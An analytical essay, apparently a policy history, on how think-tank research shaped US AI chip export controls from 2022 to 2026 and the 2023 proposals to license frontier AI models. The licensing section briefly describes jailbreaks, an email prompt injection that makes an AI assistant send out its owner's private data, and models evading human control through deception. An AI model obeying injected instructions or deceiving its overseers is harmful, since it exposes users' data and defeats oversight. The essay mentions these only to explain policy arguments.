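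Security council staff coordinate policy between agencies, so Chhabra was well placed to bring CSET's work to the officials who wrote the rule. Those officials also had reason to welcome it. In 2021 the NSCAI had complained that the Commerce Department lacked technical expertise and had yet to name a single emerging technology for control, though a 2018 law required it to. CSET's papers listed machines and suppliers and the likely effects of cutting off each one, information that few agencies could have produced quickly.

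The public had little chance to shape the first version of the rule, because BIS put it into effect in stages during October 2022 and accepted comments until February 2023. Any outside influence on the original text must have come earlier and largely in private.

CSET says that its research informed export controls, but the claim is too general to count as evidence for any particular provision.

### What else drove the rule

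BIS justified the rule on military grounds. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), the agency was concerned that China was rapidly developing supercomputers with military uses, and wanted to stop it from buying or making high-end chips for its armed forces. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* identifies another motive for the controls, the Chinese government's policy of turning commercial technology to military use. Officials could have reached these conclusions from intelligence reports without a think tank's help.

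Much of the method had also been used before. In 2020 the Commerce Department required licences for chips made for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, anywhere in the world with American equipment or software. Taiwan's TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker, complied. Khan noted in 2021 that this had worked, and BIS used the same legal device on a larger scale in 2022. Here he was describing existing government practice, so the resemblance between his paper and the 2022 rule may show that policy influenced the paper.

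Governments had also begun to restrict lithography machines before CSET's papers could have had much effect. In 2019 the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China, and Khan published his first brief on the subject that December. According to Silicon UK's *US To Squeeze Chip Choke Points To Thwart China Ambitions*, American regulators had long tried to keep China two generations behind, and the NSCAI was asking them to make the practice official. Other institutes later gave similar advice. CNAS urged the government to keep control of choke points and slow China's progress in chips.

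By autumn 2022 the White House had gone further than the commission. In September Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. He spoke at a conference held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt had founded to continue the NSCAI's work. BIS had already been restricting individual companies' sales of AI chips to China. In a background note reposted by the American Economic Association (2022), it presented the October rule as part of a wider review of China policy.

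CSET probably influenced the manufacturing provisions. Khan had proposed combining a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned fabs, more lenient treatment of foreign-owned ones, and a cut-off at 16 nm, and BIS adopted all three. This combination was more distinctive than the idea of controlling lithography, which was not distinctive by 2022. Khan published the plan 21 months before the rule, and former colleagues of his held relevant posts in the White House while officials were developing the policy. The NSCAI probably influenced these provisions too, but its influence is harder to separate from CSET's because the commission had apparently drawn on the same research.

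The research has not been shown to have influenced the chip provisions. The commission had suggested a performance threshold for AI chips, but only to identify sales that companies should report. BIS used its own thresholds to require a licence for sales to any buyer in China, which CSET and the commission had advised against.

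## How have reports shaped chip controls since 2022?

The October 2022 rule left several ways around it. Smugglers could carry chips into China, and Chinese companies could rent chips abroad or buy any chips the rule still allowed. Think tanks proposed remedies, and three became policy or came close: location checks on exported chips, limits on exports to most of the world, and a ban on selling or renting the best chips to China.

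### How many chips did smugglers move?

In an October 2023 working paper, CNAS (2023) estimated that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips into China each year if they tried. Two years later, the same researchers gave a far higher figure in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), with a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024.

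Grunewald and Fist had no count of smuggled chips to work from, because chip companies often don't know where their products end up and BIS had a single officer to cover Southeast Asia and Australasia. They therefore modelled two smuggling routes. On the first, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers and ship them to China under false labels. The model multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists had found about 70 Chinese sellers openly advertising banned Nvidia chips and had verified 25 of them, so they assumed the true number was between 38 and 150. They also assumed that the average vendor sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. On the second route, smugglers set up working cloud companies in South or Southeast Asia, buy chips in bulk and send some of them on to China.

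The authors then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value from each range and works out the total. The totals varied from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. At the median, smuggled chips would have provided about 10 per cent of the AI training computing power China acquired that year.

The inputs are very uncertain. For the first route alone, the lowest values give about 8,000 chips a year and the highest give 1.8 million, though a simulation rarely combines such extreme values. The sales figures come from press reports, which tend to cover large deals, and some of the online sellers may not have had any chips. The paper is good evidence that smuggling was extensive, but the figure of 140,000 could easily be several times too high or too low.

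Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, later added up public allegations of diverted or missing chips. By the end of 2025, the alleged total was equivalent to almost 300,000 Nvidia H100s, about a quarter of the computing power that China had imported legally or made itself. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. Epoch also made an estimate from resale vendors, but it used parts of the CNAS model, so it is not independent of the CNAS estimate.

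### Finding a chip by timing its reply

Grunewald and Fist recommended that exported chips have a way to verify their location. A server at a known location outside China sends the chip a short message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. In practice the limit is tighter, because light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space.

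A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China, since even Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km away, too far for a signal to make the round trip in that time. A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip is far away, because busy networks also delay messages. An owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive early, so changing the timing alone cannot make a distant chip look close.

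Someone could still cheat the checks by copying the secret key that identifies a chip and having another machine near the server answer in its place. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the checks, concedes that software methods are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to fake the location of thousands of chips.

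Opponents had other objections. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warned that hackers could exploit the tracking feature. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia and other members of an industry group described chip tracking as untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia weakened that objection in late 2026, when it said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use Nvidia's chip-tracking software.

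Some institutes that studied smuggling favoured tracking the chips after delivery. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* instead proposed certifying distributors and making them use approved shipping companies.

### From location checks to the Chip Security Act

The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank where Fist directs emerging technology policy, published the idea before Congress took it up. In March 2025, it answered a White House request for ideas for the AI Action Plan by suggesting lower export limits for countries with a smuggling problem and higher limits for chips that could report their location.

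On 5 May, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, announced plans for a bill on chip location checks, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Ten days later, he and seven other House members introduced the Chip Security Act, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a Senate version. Reuters' *US lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) presents the bill as a response to reports of smuggling, which Reuters and other news organisations had documented. Grunewald and Fist, who used much of the same journalism, published their estimate in June, too late to have prompted the bill.

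The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), directed the Commerce Department to require location verification within 180 days, without specifying a technique. An amended version from 15 July, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed several acceptable methods, including "ping-based location verification through a trusted, landmark server". Grunewald and Fist had recommended pings to "trusted landmark servers" a month earlier. The draft also allowed on-site audits and certifications by American companies, so exporters would no longer have needed to use location signals.

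This wording is the closest match between a report and a chip bill since 2022, and the timing fits. But no evidence, such as testimony or help with the text, connects the authors to the drafters, so CNAS's influence on the provision is unproven.

The White House had asked for the Institute for Progress's advice, and in July 2025 the administration recommended location checks, according to Legis1, a site that follows legislation. This does not show that the institute influenced the plan either, because the bill had by then been before Congress for two months and officials could have taken the idea from it.

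Think tanks also campaigned for the bill after its introduction. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, endorsed it in March 2026, citing a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled chips.

### Limits on exports to most of the world

Smugglers usually buy chips in third countries, some of which also wanted to build large AI data centres. In December 2024 Sam Winter-Levy set out US policy options in an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a foreign policy think tank. He drew on dozens of interviews with officials, companies and academics, and sorted their views into three strategies.

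Supporters of "control" wanted to keep advanced chips and model weights within a small group of allies. The best known was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected AI to transform the balance of power within a few years. He argued that a Gulf government could seize data centres on its soil or steal models from them. Other supporters worried that having more countries competing to build advanced AI would leave less time for safety testing.

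Supporters of "diffusion" wanted to sell American AI widely before Chinese companies could fill the gap. They included the investor Marc Andreessen and Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, who thought controls on models in particular might backfire. Many supporters expected AI to spread slowly through the economy, like electricity, in which case a lead of a year or two would matter little.

"Leverage" meant selling chips in return for concessions. Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI wanted buyers to accept safety and security rules, such as protecting model weights from theft. Others hoped for unrelated concessions, such as buyers distancing themselves from Huawei. Winter-Levy pointed out that this works only if the US government judges its bargaining power correctly, and that negotiations take time. Microsoft had complained about the wait for licences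 for its deal with G42, an Emirati company.

The disagreement depended largely on forecasts of how soon AI would become decisive and how soon China could export competitive chips. If powerful AI was close and China had no chips to export, strict limits would have few drawbacks and might matter a great deal. But if AI progress was slow and Chinese chips were improving, the limits would mostly give customers to Huawei.

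BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before Biden left office. It let 18 close allies buy chips with few restrictions and kept the existing bans on China and other arms-embargoed countries. Most other countries faced a national cap equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. Cloud companies could exceed the caps if they met security conditions, and small orders were exempt.

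The rule also introduced the first export control on model weights. Exporters would need a licence to send most countries the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biden's 2023 order used the same threshold. BIS exempted weights that anyone could already download.

Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), described the rule as an attempt to balance the revenue and influence that exports bring against the risks of sharing the technology. Nvidia and Oracle opposed it publicly, and Microsoft asked the new administration to relax it for friendly countries. Anthropic supported it but wanted changes. The Institute for Progress thought the exemption for small orders was too loose, because it let a company buy up to 1,700 H100s, so a smuggler with 60 shell companies could acquire about 100,000.

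Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. A week before the deadline, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) offered advice on what to do next in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it had no replacement ready.

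The Trump administration preferred individual deals. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) describes an agreement, announced that same month, to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced chips a year. Each year's imports would be ten times the basic national cap. CNAS supported the shift towards promoting exports and asked for stronger safeguards, but it published the report in July, after Trump had made the deals.

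It has not been shown that Winter-Levy or Heim and O'Keefe influenced the rule. Winter-Levy's article reported that officials were already considering national caps and controls on models, so it was at least partly a record of their plans. The case for Heim and O'Keefe's influence is stronger because the rule offered chips in exchange for better security, as they had proposed, but the government had already negotiated similar terms in the G42 deal.

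The same goes for the rule's opponents. Ball joined the White House a month before the withdrawal, so his ideas could have reached the officials involved. But large technology companies were making the same arguments, and Trump had his own reasons to discard a rule that Biden issued in his last week in office.

### The H200 decision

In March 2025 the Institute for Progress asked the government to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. It argued that the H20's fast memory made it about 20 per cent better than an H100 at running finished models, though much worse at training them. BIS restricted the H20 in April, and Trump reversed that decision in the summer. In December he approved sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing score.

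Many experts had argued against selling China chips of this quality. They included the Institute for Progress, as well as Grunewald and Fist, who thought the gap between American and Chinese chips was worth protecting. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* argues that the sales help America's competitors, because Chinese companies use Nvidia's chips mainly to train and run Chinese models. But ITIF and Khan had both warned against broad limits on chip sales.

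Lau and colleagues trace the approval to months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had built a close relationship with Trump. In the same weeks, Nvidia also defeated the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on advanced chips. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, hoped to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that Nvidia led the campaign to remove it, with White House support. Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

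Judged by the same standard as think tanks, Nvidia probably influenced both outcomes. It made specific requests, had direct access to the president and got what it wanted soon afterwards. The experts who disagreed had published their reasons but lacked similar access.

As a condition of the sales, the government was to receive 25 per cent of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. The rule limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to American users, and requires buyers to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. One condition protects orders from American customers, which was the main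 purpose of the GAIN AI Act, but BIS would enforce it through individual licences that it can change.

Commerce approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200 chips or assemble them into servers. Some of these companies have links to blacklisted firms or military suppliers. Nvidia had shipped none of the chips by May 2026 and says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. The experts did not get the policy they wanted, but the decision has changed China's supply of chips much less than they feared.

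### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip may be able to rent one in Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this gap to an October 2023 rule, in which BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not say whether the rule covered computing sold as a service. Data centres multiplied in Southeast Asia, and countries such as Malaysia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips.

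BIS released a rule on remote access to US AI chips abroad in mid-November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million points of processing power to Chinese companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100s or H200s, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model. Splitting the chips between connected sites doesn't avoid the limit.

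Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) sets out the other main provisions. Exporters must find out whether a foreign data centre has Chinese-owned customers. Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, with an exception for certain American companies. Sending them to the United Arab Emirates also requires one unless only approved firms take part. Chinese companies may still rent chips for systems that recommend products or content. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

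The legal basis is disputed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously told companies its regulations did not cover selling computing power. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it that authority. It now says the 2023 wording already covered data centres working mainly for Chinese companies, so some existing rental contracts may have been illegal all along.

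The new rule resembles Khan's 2021 proposal to vet large cloud purchases, but by 2026 officials, members of Congress and several institutes had also proposed something similar. In its announcement, BIS (2026) attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which do not usually write such rules. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The evidence does not show that reports influenced the rule.

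The AI OVERWATCH Act would put similar limits into law. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025, the same month as the H200 decision. It would let Congress block chip licences much as it can block arms sales. It would also ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, and restrict remote access to them. Lau and colleagues describe the ban in a November draft as permanent, while Eastland, writing in December, says it would last at least 18 months.

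Many institutes had recommended keeping the best chips from China, but existing rules already did so, and Trump had repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwells. The bill's main change is to make it harder for a president to lift those restrictions. That looks more like a reaction to the H200 decision than an idea from a report, and reports have not been shown to have influenced the ban.

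### The Nvidia scandal and the defence bill

On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed was a large Nvidia customer and already faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with Alice Huang on 8 November and resigned four days later. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors.

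According to The Business Times, Huang conceded under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and that he had never believed Alice Huang was a spy.

The scandal came at a convenient time for supporters of the chip bills, because congressional leaders had a last chance to add provisions to the defence bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed separate versions, which the leaders still had to reconcile. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two. House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions.

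Eastland reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December, shortly before Huang appeared at a public hearing. The final package was to include three bills:

- the AI OVERWATCH Act
- the Chip Security Act, which would now accept either location tracking or inventory monitoring
- the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, first by negotiating with allies and then by applying American rules abroad

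The bills Eastland names do not include the BLADE Act, which lawmakers had also considered. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act for makers of chipmaking equipment such as ASML. Companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version would have banned such servicing. Both houses still have to pass the defence bill, and Trump has to sign it.

Research alone cannot explain this progress. Congress had most of the same reports in late 2025, including the CNAS smuggling estimate, and still dropped the GAIN AI Act. A year later Nvidia was a much weaker opponent. The scandal probably moved the bills into the defence package, because it gave members a public example of smuggling and discredited Nvidia, which had defeated them before.

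Other events contributed. Democrats won both houses of Congress five days after the Times story, so Republicans had a reason to pass their own version before January. Both parties had been angry about the H200 sales for months, and the Chip Security Act had reached a committee vote in March. The scandal had less effect on the bills' contents, since their sponsors had introduced all three before it broke.

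It may also have hurried the Commerce rule on renting chips. Shortly before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. But officials had been working on it for some time, and they are unlikely to have written a text that lawyers describe as 132 pages long in the two and a half weeks after the Times story.

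## How did experts make the case for licensing frontier models?

Export controls affect who can buy advanced chips, but place no conditions on an American company that trains and sells its models in the United States. In 2023 executives, researchers and senators proposed licences for such companies. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a licensing agency on 16 May, and Microsoft published a similar plan nine days later. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the most detailed argument for regulating the most capable models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put licensing first in the framework for an AI law they released in September.

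Eight of the July paper's 24 authors listed an AI company among their affiliations: four listed OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere's research lab. A ninth worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six lead authors came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Tim Fist, who later helped produce the CNAS estimate of chip smuggling, was also an author. The group noted that not every author, or employer, necessarily agreed with every claim.

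### Three reasons to regulate before release

Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could seriously threaten public safety. Some of the group would have preferred to define them by how advanced they are. The dangers the group described included helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control through deception. They didn't think any existing general-purpose model could do such things, so their case rested on what later models might do.

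Their first premise was that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills sometimes arrive in a jump. Researchers had seen this with modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. The authors acknowledge that other researchers dispute whether the jumps are real. Even without such jumps, developers can't test a general-purpose model on everything it might do, and users keep finding ways to get more out of it after release. For example, asking a model to reason step by step or giving it a calculator or a search engine can improve its answers.

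Developers also struggle to prevent misuse of a model once the public has it. Users find prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get around its safeguards. Attackers can hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading it sends them the owner's private data. Harmful requests often look the same as harmless ones. For example, a propagandist and a marketing department may both ask for persuasive copy.

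The remaining premise was that models spread. Training one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running it cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build one. When Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted them online within a week. Competitors also catch up. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. And thieves may take a model before its developer releases it.

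If these claims are right, a developer might release a model without knowing what it can do, fail to stop people from misusing it, and be unable to recall the copies. A fine would come too late to prevent the harm, so the authors wanted rules for training and release as well as for sensitive uses such as policing.

The link between language models and biological attacks is open to question. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford examined a widely reported MIT exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots named four possible pandemic pathogens and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar information on Wikipedia. They suggested that controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might do more to prevent an attack than controls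 on language models.

Anderljung and colleagues had accepted part of this argument. They would count a capability as dangerous only if the model significantly increased the risk compared with what people could do without it, and they also wanted DNA suppliers to screen orders. The Wikipedia comparison is a good reason not to license the chatbots of 2023 based on one exercise, but it provides little evidence about the more capable models that they wanted to regulate.

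### A licence as the last resort

The authors recommended three "building blocks" for regulation. The government would support a process in which AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives helped write safety standards. It would protect whistleblowers and require developers to register and report on their work. It would also make sure developers complied with the standards.

The authors described three ways to get developers to comply, each stricter than the last. Developers could certify themselves voluntarily, which the authors thought was unlikely to be enough. A regulator could be given the power to investigate developers, publicise violations and impose fines. The strictest option was a licence, which would let the government intervene before a release instead of punishing a developer afterwards.

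The experts thought licensing was "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also warned that acting too early could lock in bad rules, and wanted the government to invest first in better tests and expert staff.

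If licensing became necessary, a developer would have to show that it had met the safety standards to get permission to release a frontier model widely. It would have to assess the model's dangerous capabilities, check how reliably the model did what its users and developers intended, and let outside experts examine it. The restrictions would depend on the results. A chatbot that answers elementary biology questions would need none. An assistant that could help design vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would escape them, would need strong safeguards. A developer whose model could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture should not release it and should consider deleting it. After release, developers might run a lighter assessment every three months.

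The government might also license development, because a model can cause harm before its release if someone steals it or the company uses it internally. Before starting a training run, a developer would have to show that it could protect the model's weights and had assessed the risks.

Either licence would require a way to decide which models it covered, preferably before training began. The authors made no firm recommendation, but one option they gave was a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which was probably more than anyone had used at the time. They thought a company that could afford so much computation could probably afford to comply. Biden's executive order adopted the same number that October for its reporting rule.

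Several experts told Axios in July 2023 that computing power was a faulty measure, because more of it doesn't necessarily mean more risk. Small models can be dangerous too. Guha and colleagues cite a specialised drug-discovery model that produced 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons, in under six hours on a company's own server. Anderljung and colleagues knew of this experiment and wanted more targeted laws for such specialised models.

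Some experts suggested lowering the compute threshold over time to keep pace with better algorithms. They also suggested minimal rules for openly releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth as much compute, because others could train such a model further until it crossed the threshold. These changes would make the rule more complicated and extend it to smaller developers. A compute threshold is easier to defend as a way of choosing which models to test than as a measure of danger, since a model that passed the tests could go on sale without further restrictions. The threshold would still miss any dangerous model trained with less compute.

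### What Altman and Microsoft proposed

Altman told the senators he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. In his opening statement he suggested requirements for developing and releasing such models. Pillsbury reports that Senators Dick Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker supported a federal AI agency at the same hearing. Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, afterwards called Altman "night and day compared to other CEOs".

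In *Governing AI*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), proposed a new agency to license "highly capable" models. Smith said in a speech that developers would tell the agency about a model's testing before deploying it (GeekWire, *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?*). Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft also wanted licences for the data centres that train and run these models. Under Smith's proposal, developers and the cloud companies that serve them would have duties similar to those of banks, which must verify their customers' identities and watch for suspicious transactions.

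He separately proposed rules for AI that controls electricity grids, water systems or city traffic. Operators would have to build in "safety brakes", ways to disengage the AI if it behaved unexpectedly, and run it in a licensed data centre, where people would have a second chance to intervene. These rules depended on how people used the AI, and most of them would have applied regardless of how much computation went into training it.

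Microsoft had an obvious stake in licensing. It was OpenAI's partner and had built a supercomputer in Iowa, with more than 10,000 graphics chips, that OpenAI used to develop its GPT models. Smith wrote that licensed data centres need not belong to large cloud companies, but few applicants would have been better prepared than Microsoft.

Smaller companies thought licences would protect the leading companies. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which made open models, told Axios that a licence could let "a handful of firms" continue advanced research while shutting out most other developers. Some critics expected licensing to harm open models first, because a developer who publishes the weights can't control what others do with them. Hawley also told Axios that an onerous system that only the largest companies could satisfy would "defeat the purpose". Blumenthal said smaller companies could comply,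 but did not explain how.

Supporters replied that a high threshold would exempt nearly everyone. Smith wanted to cover only a small number of very advanced models. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply, and powers to stop licensed companies from abusing their dominance. This is a fair answer for start-ups that build products on someone else's model, but less reassuring for those that hope to compete with OpenAI, because they would cross the threshold just as they became serious rivals.

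Large companies were divided over licensing, however. IBM warned that it would be "an enormous obstacle", and both IBM and Google preferred to rely on existing agencies. If licensing simply benefited big companies, more of them should have asked for it. Altman later became more cautious about regulation, and in May 2025 he told a Senate committee that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI down (Fortune, 2025). Paul Barrett of New York University had predicted in 2023 that companies would welcome regulation in general and then find fault with each specific bill. But Altman's shift also fits badly with the theory that OpenAI wanted licences to keep out competitors, because OpenAI had more competitors in 2025 than in 2023.

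### The senators' framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023). Under the text published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal, an independent oversight body would license companies that developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules.

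The rest of the framework, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), went well beyond frontier models. It would let people sue AI companies for harms such as breaches of privacy, use export controls to keep advanced models and hardware from China and Russia, and give children special protection. It was milder than the word "licensing" suggests in that the senators set out what a company must do to hold a licence, but did not say that the government would approve each model before release. Hawley had told Axios in July that he had in mind something closer to disclosure, with some guardrails.

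| Proposal in 2023 | Who would need a licence | Stage | Who would issue it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 16 May | Developers above a certain scale of capabilities | Development and release | A new agency |
| Microsoft, 25 May | Developers of highly capable models, and certain data centres | Before deployment | A new agency |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July | Developers of frontier models, if the evidence justified it | Before wide release, possibly before training | Left open |
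| Blumenthal and Hawley, September | Companies developing models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses | Not specified, but with testing before deployment | An independent oversight body |

The two senators had joined the discussion of licensing before the paper appeared. Hawley had called for licences in a set of principles he released in June. The paper also cites the May hearing in a footnote to its section on licensing, which quotes Jason Matheny of RAND as wanting "a licensing regime". The senators' staff could still have read the paper, since it appeared two months before the framework.

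The authors had held a workshop on a draft, so some of their ideas may have circulated before publication. For example, OpenAI staff who worked on the paper could have advised Altman, who could have passed the ideas on to the senators. No public record shows that this happened.

The two texts differ in their most specific proposals. Blumenthal and Hawley would have required the makers of GPT-4 to get a licence immediately, which the paper's authors had thought might be excessive. The senators also covered facial recognition, a specialised technology outside the paper's scope, and did not use the paper's compute threshold or risk levels. Both texts include testing, audits and incident reports, but these were common proposals by then.

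Microsoft's plan left a more visible trace, since the senators also wanted "safety brakes", but they used the phrase to mean telling people when AI had made a decision about them and letting them ask for a human review. Four days after the announcement, Microsoft said in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) that the framework included many of its principles. Someone in the senators' offices may well have read Microsoft's plan, but the shared phrase is unrelated to the licence for frontier models.

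Other organisations responded to the framework after its release. CSET pointed out that its executive director had told a House committee in June that the government might need a body to "license AI software". It offered its work on AI incidents to help with the details, but did not claim to have supplied the licensing proposal. *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a letter to congressional leaders from the advocacy groups Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, backed a similar but stricter system. Under it, a developer would have to show that an advanced model was safe, fair and reliable, and that its benefits outweighed its risks.

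Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of 2023. In September 2025, he and Hawley introduced a bill on frontier models that was narrower than the framework. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a federal evaluation programme. Developers that deployed such a model without taking part would be fined $1 million a day.

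### Comparisons with drugs, aircraft and nuclear material

Supporters of licensing often compared AI with industries that already need the government's permission to operate. Anderljung and colleagues named air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. In these industries a failure can injure or ruin many people who could not have judged the risk for themselves, and a penalty afterwards does not undo the damage. If frontier models are similar, requiring prior approval is ordinary practice and needs little further justification.

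Drug approval is the closest match to a licence to release a model. An American company must give regulators evidence from trials before it can sell a new drug. But those trials test the drug on a particular disease at a known dose, and the molecule doesn't change after approval. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, and users can alter what it does by training it further or connecting it to other software. The authors cited these features as reasons to regulate models, but the same features make it hard to say what a licence would certify.

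The history of drug regulation also differs. In 1938, after a toxic medicine had killed more than 100 people, Congress first required companies to show that drugs were safe before selling them. Supporters of AI licensing were asking Congress to act before a comparable disaster. Acting early may be sensible if the first disaster could be enormous, but regulators would have to write the tests without knowing how models fail.

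To justify licensing the development of frontier models, experts pointed to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before anyone can test them in flight. They also cited a federal programme that requires laboratories holding dangerous pathogens and toxins to register, follow handling rules and submit to inspections. Both examples show that American law sometimes controls research itself. But aircraft inspectors have decades of accident records to learn from, whereas the science of AI evaluation is "very much in its infancy", according to *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), in which the RAND analyst Gregory Smith argues for licensing.

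Speakers at the May 2023 hearing called for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear material while national regulators license power stations. The agency's inspectors can weigh uranium and seal containers, but nobody can do the same with model weights, which anyone who has them can copy without changing the original. Advanced chips are a better parallel to nuclear material because they are physical, expensive and made by very few companies, which helps explain why several proposals covered data centres as well as models.

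Some of the comparisons did not involve prior approval. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute wanted a licensing body similar to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, but that agency does not approve cars before they go on sale. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the agency can investigate defects and order recalls. Brad Smith told the story of Elisha Otis, who had no licence when he cut the cable of his own lift at a New York fair in 1854 to persuade customers that its brake would hold.

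Guha and colleagues cited a precedent less favourable to regulation. In 2010, after scientists announced a cell with a synthetic genome, Congress held a hearing and commentators feared that amateurs would create new diseases. The predicted disasters did not follow. This example is a reason not to choose only precedents that favour regulation, although one false alarm about biology doesn't show that the concern about AI is also false.

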